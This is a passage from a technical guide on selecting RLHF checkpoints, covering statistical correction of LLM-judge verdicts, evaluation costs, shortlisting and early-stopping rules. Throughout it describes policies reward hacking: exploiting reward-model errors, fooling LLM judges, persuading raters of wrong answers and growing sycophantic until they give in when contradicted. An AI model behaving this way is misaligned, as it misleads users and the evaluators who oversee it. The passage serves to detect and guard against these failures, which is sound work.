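In symbols, if p is the judge's win rate on the n prompts, Ŷ is 1 when the judge prefers the first checkpoint and 0 otherwise, and Y is the same for the human vote, the estimate of the human win rate is

θ̂ = p − (1/m)·Σ(Ŷ − Y),

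where the sum runs over the m prompts with both verdicts. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the human votes reveal the judge's average error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance, which in terms of the agreement rate a is

p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − a) − (p − θ)²]/m,

where θ is the true human win rate and p now stands for the judge's true win rate. Human votes alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m.

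Suppose a judge compares checkpoints 4 and 8 on 2,000 prompts and prefers checkpoint 4 on 46% of them, because checkpoint 8 writes longer answers. On 200 other prompts, people prefer checkpoint 4 on 60% and the judge on 45%, and the two disagree on 60 prompts. The judge therefore underestimates checkpoint 4's win rate by 15 points on average, so the corrected estimate is 46% + 15% = 61%. Without the correction, checkpoint 8 would have looked clearly better, because the judge's win rate for checkpoint 4 is 3.6 standard errors below 50%.

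The human votes alone give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The corrected estimate, which also uses 2,000 judge verdicts, is less precise, with a standard error of 3.9 points.

This happens because plain PPI trusts every verdict fully, so each disagreement adds noise. PPI++, a later version, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

θ̂ = human win rate + λ·(judge's win rate on the n prompts − judge's win rate on the m prompts).

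With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ gives a variance of

θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − r²·n/(n + m)],

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human votes. In the example, the best λ is about 0.39, the estimate is 60.4% and the standard error is 3.2 points. That is as precise as about 240 human votes.

The next table shows how much a judge adds to 200 human votes when it also compares 2,000 more pairs, assuming the true win rate is near 50% and the judge errs equally in both directions.

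| Agreement rate | Plain PPI is worth | PPI++ is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 145 human votes | 227 human votes |
| 75% | 182 | 259 |
| 80% | 222 | 297 |
| 90% | 400 | 478 |

Near a tie, plain PPI beats human votes alone only if the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time, or 77.5% with ten judge verdicts per human vote. PPI++ can't do worse than human votes alone in large samples, but its gain depends on the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human votes. GPT-5.2's verdicts have a correlation of 0.18 with the votes on GPT-4-1106-Preview, so the gain there would be about 3%, however many verdicts it gave. Having the judge rate more than about ten times as many pairs as people do adds little, because n/(n + m), where n is the number of pairs the judge rates and m the number people rate, is already above 0.9.

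### Gains measured in 2026

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They gave each method a random tenth of the human votes (41 to 49 votes) and checked whether its 90% confidence intervals contained the win rate from all the votes. Over 1,000 random splits, the intervals based on raw judge verdicts never contained that win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and models. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI.

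The experiment did not include the simplest baseline, which is to ignore the judge and use only the human votes. A standard 90% interval computed from 41 to 49 human votes is about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. PPI++ probably did worse because the judges were too weak and there were too few votes to estimate λ well. The experiment is good evidence that the correction removes the judge's bias, but it gives no evidence that the correction saves human votes at this sample size.

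Xu and Sun also say that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice, because it gives the judge the same weight, λ, on every prompt. If a judge is reliable on some prompts and misleading on others, the good and bad verdicts can cancel out. In a case they construct, λ = 0 is optimal and PPI++ gains nothing, but using only the predictions from the reliable region lowers the variance by up to 16%. A team could similarly set the judge's weight separately for, say, coding and medical prompts, provided it has enough human votes in each group.

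Another option is to limit how wrong the judge is assumed to be. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the human-labelled data to estimate a range for each of the judge's two error rates and rule out values outside it. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. Their method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The largest gains came with few human labels. However, they estimated one model's failure rate, and a bias that is harmless there could reverse a close comparison between two checkpoints.

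All these methods require people to rate a random sample of pairs. A team that collects more votes on its most closely matched checkpoints breaks this rule when it fits a ranking to all the results. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of its probability of being collected. In large samples, their estimates are at least as precise as those from human votes alone, and in simulations the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%.

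### Judges with large errors

The riskiest shortcut is to use human labels from one checkpoint to correct the judge's scores for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two LLM judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers.

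| Estimate of Gemma's lead on biology (points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with error rates shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The third row uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, an older method that estimates how often the judge passes right answers and rejects wrong ones, then uses those rates to estimate true accuracy from the judge's scores. It divides by Youden's J, the sum of the two rates minus 1, which magnifies errors when the judge is close to guessing. For Gemma's answers, J was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. Using the same error rates for both models made the wrong result worse, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead about threefold.

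On mathematics, where the judges were better and the models almost equal, PPI++ estimated the difference between the models to within about 1 point of the truth, but the raw scores and the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

Late checkpoints are the most likely to have learned answers that fool an LLM judge, so the judge's error rates on checkpoint 4 are a poor guide to its error rates on checkpoint 8. Human votes on a head-to-head comparison cover both checkpoints, but if you compare each checkpoint with a fixed baseline, each needs its own human votes.

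The same objection applies to a more ambitious method from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, they use past human votes to learn each judge's sensitivity and biases, then rank a new model from judge verdicts alone. They assume the judge treats the new model's answers like past ones with the same features, such as length and formatting. They also prove that more judge verdicts can't remove the uncertainty left by the past human votes.

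### What the comparisons cost

The best published price comparison comes from the Rubric Dropout experiments by Yang and colleagues. Their training judge, GPT-4o-mini, is listed at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Their gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $3 and $15, or 20 and 25 times as much.

Suppose grading an answer takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and training lasts 600 steps with 64 prompts a step. Each prompt gets 16 answers, as in their experiments. The training judge then grades about 614,000 answers for about $370. The gold judge would cost about $8,300 for the same work, but only about $400 to grade 1,000 test answers every 20 steps. A judge that is too expensive for training can therefore be cheap enough for comparing checkpoints.

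The next table estimates the cost of comparing two checkpoints, assuming that:

- general raters take four minutes per pair and cost $30 an hour;
- specialists take 15 minutes and cost $120 an hour;
- the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the prices above, sees each pair in both orders, and uses 2,000 input and 200 output tokens each time;
- the judge agrees with people 68% of the time, and its disagreements are random.

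| Scorer | Cost per pair | Checkpoint 4 against 8 | Checkpoint 4 against 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | $2 | 170 pairs, $340 | 4,700 pairs, $9,400 |
| Specialists | $30 | 170 pairs, $5,100 | 4,700 pairs, $141,000 |
| LLM judge | $0.018 | 1,300 pairs, $23 | 36,000 pairs, $650 |

Even after adjusting for its noise, the judge is about 14 times cheaper than general raters. The prices would have to be far off for raters to be cheaper, so the reason to pay people is to check the judge for bias. For the larger comparison, finding 36,000 suitable prompts may be harder than paying the judge.

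A second reward model has a fixed cost and then costs almost nothing per answer. If fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 comparisons takes 20 GPU hours at $3 an hour, it costs $60, probably less than the engineer's time to set it up. Scoring 2,000 answers from each of eight checkpoints adds a few dollars. The preference data can cost far more. Buying 5,000 new comparisons at $2 each costs $10,000, while setting aside a tenth of the existing ones costs nothing extra but slightly weakens the training reward model.

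Whether PPI++ pays off depends on what the human votes cost. Running the judge on the 200 pairs that people rate and 2,000 extra pairs costs about $40. At 68% agreement, this adds the equivalent of 27 human votes, which would cost $54 from general raters and about $800 from specialists. At 80% agreement, it adds the equivalent of 97 votes, which would cost about $190 and $2,900. For general raters and a mediocre judge, it's simpler to buy 20 more votes.

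## The selection procedure from saved checkpoints to a decision

A held-out reward model can grade every checkpoint for a few dollars. Human votes are expensive, so they should go only to the two or three checkpoints where they can change the choice. The procedure below therefore starts with the cheapest scorers and drops candidates before moving to more expensive ones. The team should write down the prompts, the scorers, the margin for dropping a checkpoint and the final decision rule before it looks at any scores, for the same reason that it fixes the judge's prompt in advance.

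### Saving checkpoints

How often to save depends on how flat the quality curve is near its peak. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a checkpoint at a distance Δ from the peak d* has a regret of about β·Δ²/(2d*). If checkpoints are h apart, one of them lies within h/2 of the peak, so the spacing alone adds at most about β·h²/(8d*) of regret. With β = 0.4 and d* = 4.5, that is 0.01 for a spacing of 1, 0.04 for a spacing of 2 and 0.18 for a spacing of 4. Eight checkpoints are plenty in the running example, and four would be almost enough. Disk space is rarely the constraint, since a 7-billion-parameter policy takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but extra checkpoints near the peak only add candidates that are too similar to tell apart.

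If the last checkpoint scores best, the peak may lie beyond the end of the run, and the team can't tell without training further. If the first scores best, the team started saving too late. A penalty on KL distance can slow the policy's drift, so late checkpoints bunch together. Plotting scores against KL distance as well as step number shows whether this has happened.

### Prompts inside and outside the training domain

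The team needs separate sets of prompts for the held-out reward model, the LLM judge, the human raters and the final estimate. Each set should contain some prompts like those used in training and some unlike them, with separate scores for the two kinds, because a policy can keep improving on familiar prompts while getting worse on unfamiliar ones.

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear case of this in *RECURSE*, where they trained judges rather than assistants. Each judge graded answers against a rubric, and a copy of the same model scored its reasoning to supply the training reward. Between steps 130 and 200, the accuracy of the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 73.7% to 75.9% on 100 difficult prompts from the training domain with human-verified verdicts. Over the same steps, its accuracy on HealthBench fell from 85.9% to 82.9%, close to its level before training, and its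 correlation with human ratings of summaries fell from 0.441 to 0.345, below the untrained model's 0.422.

Liu and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing a checkpoint. Regret here is how many points the chosen checkpoint scores below the best one on each benchmark, averaged over four benchmarks outside the training domain.

| Selection rule | Qwen3.5-9B: step chosen | Regret | Gemma-4-E4B: step chosen | Regret |
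|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 130 | 1.20 | 160 | 0.49 |
| Judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts | 180 | 5.41 | 160 | 0.49 |
| Correlation of the training reward with human-verified scores | 200 | 5.51 | 110 | 1.23 |
| Last checkpoint | 200 | 5.51 | 200 | 0.95 |

The combined index is

V = (A + 2(1 − e))/3,

where A is the judge's accuracy on the 100 prompts and e is the average error of the training reward on those prompts, as a fraction of its scale. The error counts double because the training algorithm learns from differences between two rewards, and both can be wrong.

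The table covers only one run per model, and on Gemma the index did no better than plain accuracy. On Qwen, more than half of the gap between steps 130 and 200 seems to come from the summary benchmark, whose correlation appears to be counted in hundredths. The index also depends on human labels, since it needs the 100 verified prompts.

For assistants, a team could similarly measure both each checkpoint's quality and how well the training reward still agrees with people on that checkpoint's own answers. A sharp fall in agreement suggests that the policy has moved to answers the reward model grades inaccurately. Bai and colleagues found that better answers are harder to rank, so some decline is normal.

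### Sampling the answers once

Each checkpoint answers every prompt once, with the settings planned for release, and the team stores the answers. Every scorer can then grade the same answers, so two scorers can't disagree because they graded different samples.

Two problems are easy to detect at this stage. If later checkpoints produce longer answers, more of them will be cut off at the length limit, and a judge may mark them down for being incomplete. The team can detect this by checking whether the share of answers that reach the limit rises across checkpoints. The error bars may also be too narrow, for instance because the team treated several answers to one prompt as independent. To check, the team can sample one checkpoint twice with different random seeds and score the two sets as if they came from different checkpoints. If the scores differ by much more than the error bars allow, the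 error bars aren't reliable for comparing different checkpoints either.

### From eight checkpoints to one

The team scores all the checkpoints with the held-out reward model and keeps a shortlist. The margin for the shortlist should allow for the scorer's possible bias as well as its sampling noise, because no later step can bring back a checkpoint dropped here. A reasonable rule is to keep every checkpoint close to the highest score, plus the one saved just before the earliest of them. Including that extra checkpoint takes little extra work and helps if the reward model scores late checkpoints too high. The main warning sign is a held-out curve that rises as steadily as the training reward, which can mean that the held-out and training reward models share errors.

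An LLM judge from another model family then compares each shortlisted checkpoint with the one the reward model scored highest, using new prompts. If the judge ranks the earliest shortlisted checkpoint first, the team should add the checkpoints before it, since the reward model's shortlist may start too late in the run.

Human raters compare the two or three finalists. These are often so close that, after a few hundred votes, the error bar on the win rate still includes 50%. That's a good reason to stop buying votes and take the earlier finalist. The raters' prompts should include questions with known answers, because raters who accept more wrong answers from the later checkpoint will also overrate it.

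Finally, the team estimates the chosen checkpoint's quality on fresh prompts. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows how much this can change the estimated gain. It covers 75 supervised fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each, and the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers chose the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck with particular questions.

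The study also covered selection with separate validation questions. Across 60 of its mathematics runs, using about 310 questions instead of 32 improved the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by 0.32 points. Even with the larger set, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by only 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). A replication on 12 new runs with commonsense questions gave a gain of 0.09 points, again with an interval that included zero. Choosing by validation loss, the usual method, was 0.70 and 0.96 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint in the two sets of runs.

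These results probably understate how much selection can help in RLHF. Fine-tuning on example answers gives the model no reward to exploit, so the last checkpoint is usually near the best, whereas overoptimization in RLHF can make the last checkpoint much worse than the best one. The study still gives a good reason to keep the last checkpoint as a candidate until the end and to test on fresh prompts whether the chosen checkpoint beats it.

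### Highest score, earliest tie or consecutive declines

The simplest decision rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest score. A more cautious rule is to choose the earliest checkpoint that the team can't distinguish from the best using the data. A third is to score checkpoints during training, stop after k declines in a row and keep the best checkpoint so far.

The table shows the results of applying all three to the running example, for scorers with different errors per unit of d. The scores contain no noise, and two checkpoints count as tied if their scores are within 0.15 of each other. Regret is in brackets.

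| Scorer's error per unit of d | Highest score | Earliest tied with the best | Stop after two declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4 (0) | 2 (0.34) | Stops at 6, keeps 4 (0) |
| 0 | 4 (0) | 3 (0.10) | Stops at 6, keeps 4 (0) |
| 0.1 | 6 (0.08) | 4 (0) | Stops at 8, keeps 6 (0.08) |
| 0.2 | 7 (0.23) | 6 (0.08) | Never stops early, keeps 7 (0.23) |
| 0.3 | 8 (0.44) | 7 (0.23) | Never stops early, keeps 8 (0.44) |

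Taking the earliest tied checkpoint loses some quality when the scorer is accurate or underrates late checkpoints, and helps when the scorer overrates them. A scorer that shares errors with the training reward overrates late checkpoints, so this rule is usually better. But the rule needs a sensible margin. With only 50 prompts, almost every checkpoint is tied with the best, and the rule would choose one of the first, with a regret of up to 0.78. The team should therefore set the margin at the largest loss it would accept, and collect enough data to make the error bars narrower than that.

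In every row, stopping after two declines keeps the same checkpoint as choosing the highest score, so its only advantage in this example is the saved training time. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds the rule into a scheduler, the program that assigns a shared cluster's GPUs to training jobs. All of its results come from a simulator with artificial training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the others it rose to the end. The scheduler received a noisy quality score after every 15% of a run and stopped the run after two declines in a row.

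Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were overoptimizing (its precision). It caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs (its recall) and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones by mistake (its false-positive rate). Stopping every RLHF run at 65% of its length wrongly cut off 64.5% of the healthy runs. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimizing runs.

More noise made the rule less reliable. At a noise level of 0.05, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%. At 0.12, they fell to 81.1% and 69.6%, and the rule stopped 14% of the healthy runs. Scoring after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while scoring after every 30% saved less than 1%, because the run was almost over by the time two declines had appeared.

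The simulator makes the task easier than it is in practice. Its quality scores are noisy but unbiased, so the results don't show how the procedure would perform with a scorer that shares errors with the training reward. Its healthy runs also keep improving to the end, whereas real ones often level off. If eight checkpoints are equally good and the scoring errors are independent, the scores will still fall twice in a row at some point 67% of the time, and three times in a row 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main missing test is a replay on real training records.

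The medical run with the weak verifier, described in the section on LLM judges, is a small example of such a test. It was scored every 50 steps, and its HealthBench score fell at steps 250 and 300. Following that score, the rule would have stopped at step 300, kept the best checkpoint, step 200, and skipped the last third of the run. Following the panel's score, the rule would not have shortened the run, because that score first fell twice in a row at steps 400 and 450, when the run was over.

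It would be safer to compare each new checkpoint with the best one so far on the same prompts and stop only when the new one is worse by more than the error bar. A series of small declines on a plateau then wouldn't end the run.

### Signals that need no outside scorer

Some signals from the policy or the training logs take almost no compute. They can show when to start examining checkpoints closely, but they don't replace a held-out scorer.

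The self-internalization gap of Mahmoud and colleagues compares the policy with itself. If the rubric is in the policy's system prompt, the policy knows what the grader will look for and can write accordingly. Training should teach it to write that way without seeing the rubric. To measure how far it has got, the researchers sample answers o from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how probable the policy finds the same answers without the rubric:

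gap = average of [ℓ(o without the rubric) − ℓ(o with the rubric)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers come to resemble the ones it writes with the rubric in view. Each checkpoint needs ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and no judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the gap with the score from their panel of three frontier judges. Within each of their four main runs, the two had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. Under the weak verifiers, the gap levelled off or reversed partway through, but the training reward showed no such change. They also ruled out answer length as the explanation.

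This is promising, but there was only one run per setting. Both measures rise early in training, which raises their correlation over the whole run even if they disagree near the peak. A window of 100 steps is also wide for a run of about 450. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score peaked at step 250, so a gap that peaked at step 150 would have counted as a match, even though step 150 scored 0.275 on HealthBench, below the last checkpoint's 0.277.

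The gap also measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal a bad rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of the run, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the final checkpoint.

A second signal looks for unusual answers in the reward model's internal representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model that compresses each answer into a vector s and discards information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. They recorded the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors for answers from the starting policy, and measured how far a later answer lies from them with the Mahalanobis distance:

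D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting policy's answers hardly vary. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each answer a p-value. The signal is the share of answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. At that threshold, the share would be about 1% if the policy hadn't changed, and Miao and colleagues propose stopping training early when it rises.

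To check whether this distance signals reward hacking, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers that showed common patterns of it. Across four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, the labelled answers consistently lay far from the starting policy's answers, while the others stayed close. Because GPT-4 looked for known patterns, the check can't show whether the distance also catches faults GPT-4 would miss. An answer can also lie far away because it's better than anything the starting policy wrote. The pattern didn't appear in ordinary reward models, so a team would have to train the kind Miao and colleagues used. They also use the distance as a penalty during training. A policy trained that way learns to keep the distance small, so it is a poor independent signal for choosing among that policy's checkpoints.

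*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* selects a checkpoint using only the training log. For each checkpoint, it takes the prompts from the preceding training steps and measures the policy's uncertainty on each prompt as the average negative log-probability per token of its answers. The checkpoint's score is the average training reward on the most uncertain p% of those prompts, with p usually between 3 and 10. The rationale is that rewards on hard prompts reflect a policy's ability better than rewards on easy ones.

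The researchers tested their method on three models with at most 1 billion parameters, trained on three sets of mathematics problems and evaluated on four benchmarks. Their method was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 combinations, and the last checkpoint was best or tied for best in 7. However, they chose p for each model by its accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks. The largest gains came on a competition set of 50 problems, where one problem changes accuracy by two percentage points.

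For RLHF, the bigger problem is that the score is still an average of the training reward. In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so the reward nearly matches gold quality. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that has learned to exploit them will also earn high rewards on hard prompts.

The fine-tuning study tested another selection method that needs no labels. It finds the most common answer to each question across the run's checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that matches those answers most often. In the mathematics runs, it scored 0.85 points higher than selection by validation loss, but its 0.15-point gain over the last checkpoint was within the margin of error. The method works for short answers that can match exactly, but two good essays rarely share a sentence, so it has no obvious equivalent for a chat assistant.

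### When the scorers disagree

Before interpreting a disagreement, the team should check that it is larger than the error bars and affects the choice. If the reward model ranks checkpoint 5 highest and the judge ranks checkpoint 4 highest, either checkpoint is acceptable. The table covers larger disagreements, where one ranks a late checkpoint highest and the other an early one.

| Scores for the late checkpoint, compared with the early one | Likely cause | Next measurement |
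|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward model higher, judge lower | The reward model shares data or a base model with the training reward and overrates the same answers | Human votes on about 100 pairs where the two scorers disagree |
| Judge higher, human raters lower | The judge favours length, formatting or answers that resemble its own, or the raters saw different answers | The judge's verdicts on exactly the texts the raters saw, then the raters' written comments |
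| Judge with the rubric higher, judge without it lower | The rubric rewards added content and hardly penalizes errors or padding | Human comparisons without the rubric, plus a count of false claims in both sets of answers |
| All scorers higher | The policy has improved, or the scorers share a bias | Questions with known answers, and a test for whichever feature has grown most since the early checkpoint |

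In the first case, human votes are most useful on the disputed pairs, because pairs on which the two scorers agree don't show which of them is right. If raters side with the judge in 65 of 100 disputed pairs, the result is three standard errors from an even split, which is strong evidence against the reward model. These votes don't give a valid estimate of the win rate between the checkpoints, because the disputed pairs aren't a random sample.

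When the judge and the raters disagree, the team should first check whether they scored the same texts. Much of the gap that Bai and colleagues found between their reward model's predictions and crowdworkers' choices came from scoring different conversations. If the raters favour the late checkpoint and the judge favours the early one, the better next step is to test both checkpoints on questions with known answers, because training can teach a policy to persuade raters of wrong answers.

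Agreement among all the scorers is harder to interpret, because a real improvement and a shared bias look the same in the scores. If the late checkpoint is also the last one, the team can continue the run to help distinguish them, since the scores should eventually level off if the improvement is real but can keep climbing if the scorers share a bias.

### Choosing one of eight checkpoints for $1,000

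The following example applies the procedure to the eight checkpoints from the first section, at the prices from the previous one. All the scores are invented. The held-out reward model shares a small error with the training reward, 0.1 per unit of d, while the judge and the raters have no bias. The team sets its rules in advance:

1. Keep every checkpoint within 0.15 of the reward model's highest score, plus the next earlier one.
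2. Have the judge compare each of these with the reward model's favourite, and drop any with a win rate more than two standard errors below 50%.
3. Have people compare the earliest and latest finalists, and take the earlier one unless the later one wins by more than two standard errors.

Fine-tuning the held-out reward model and scoring 2,000 prompts per checkpoint costs about $65. If the score difference between two checkpoints on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 2, the average difference over 2,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.045 and a 95% error bar of ±0.09. The LLM judge then makes four comparisons on 2,000 new prompts for $144, with an error bar of ±2.2 points. Three hundred human comparisons cost $600.

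| Checkpoint | Gold quality (unknown to the team) | Held-out reward model (differences ±0.09) | Judge: win rate against checkpoint 5 (±2.2) | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.62 | – | – |
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.00 | 46.8% | – |
| 4 | 1.78 | 2.17 | 50.9% | 159 of 300 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 2.31 | – | – |
| 6 | 1.70 | 2.27 | 48.6% | 141 of 300 |
| 7 | 1.55 | 2.26 | 44.9% | – |
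| 8 | 1.35 | 2.10 | – | – |

Checkpoint 5 has the highest reward model score, and checkpoints 4, 6 and 7 score within 0.15 of it. The shortlist also includes checkpoint 3 because it comes just before this group. The judge's results rule out checkpoints 3 and 7, leaving 4, 5 and 6.

Raters then prefer checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 6 in 159 of 300 comparisons, or 53%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 59%. This doesn't show that either checkpoint is better. The rule selects checkpoint 6 only if it is clearly better, so the team keeps checkpoint 4, which has a regret of zero.

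The remaining money pays for 90 human comparisons of checkpoint 4 with the starting policy on fresh prompts, which cost $180. Checkpoint 4 wins 75, or 83%, with an interval from 76% to 91%. Its true win rate is 86%. The total cost is $989.

The reward model alone would have chosen checkpoint 5, with a regret below 0.001, for $65. The other $924 made no practical difference to the choice in this run, but it paid for protection against a reward model with a larger bias.

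If the reward model's error were 0.3 per unit of d instead, it would score checkpoint 8 highest, and the shortlist would be checkpoints 6, 7 and 8, which includes none of the best ones. But the judge would pick checkpoint 7 over checkpoint 8 in about 55% of comparisons, and checkpoint 6 over checkpoint 8 in about 59%. Because the judge's top choice would be the earliest checkpoint on the shortlist, the team would add checkpoints 4 and 5 at $36 per comparison. It would end up with a choice similar to the one it made before.

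### An error that every scorer shares

The procedure fails if the judge and the raters have the same bias. Suppose training has made the policy steadily more agreeable, and the reward model, the judge and the raters all give higher scores for this, so that each overrates a checkpoint by 0.3 per unit of d. Gold quality reflects what users would think after a few weeks, when they would have tired of the flattery.

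The reward model's scores now rise to 3.50, 3.65 and 3.75 for checkpoints 6, 7 and 8. Checkpoint 4 scores 2.98 and drops out in the first step. In the judge's comparisons against checkpoint 8, checkpoint 6 has a win rate of 44% and is eliminated, while checkpoint 7 has a win rate of 48.2% and stays in. Raters prefer checkpoint 8 to checkpoint 7 in 157 of 300 comparisons. That's too close to call, so the team follows the rule in favour of earlier checkpoints and takes checkpoint 7, with a regret of 0.23. The rule has prevented the worst choice, but the team can apply it only to the checkpoints that are left.

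Keeping checkpoint 4 on the shortlist wouldn't have helped, because the raters would have preferred checkpoint 7 to it about 66% of the time, although on reflection they would choose checkpoint 4 in 56% of comparisons.

The final estimate on fresh prompts does not reveal the problem either. Raters would prefer checkpoint 7 to the starting policy in about 88 of 90 comparisons, more than the 75 that checkpoint 4 won in the successful run, so the failed selection looks better. Testing on questions with known answers would also miss the problem if the policy is still right when nobody contradicts it. The team would have to ask 500 such questions, object to each correct answer and use a program to count how often the policy gives in. If checkpoint 4 gave in 12% of the time and checkpoint 7 gave in 30% of the time, the difference would be unmistakable.
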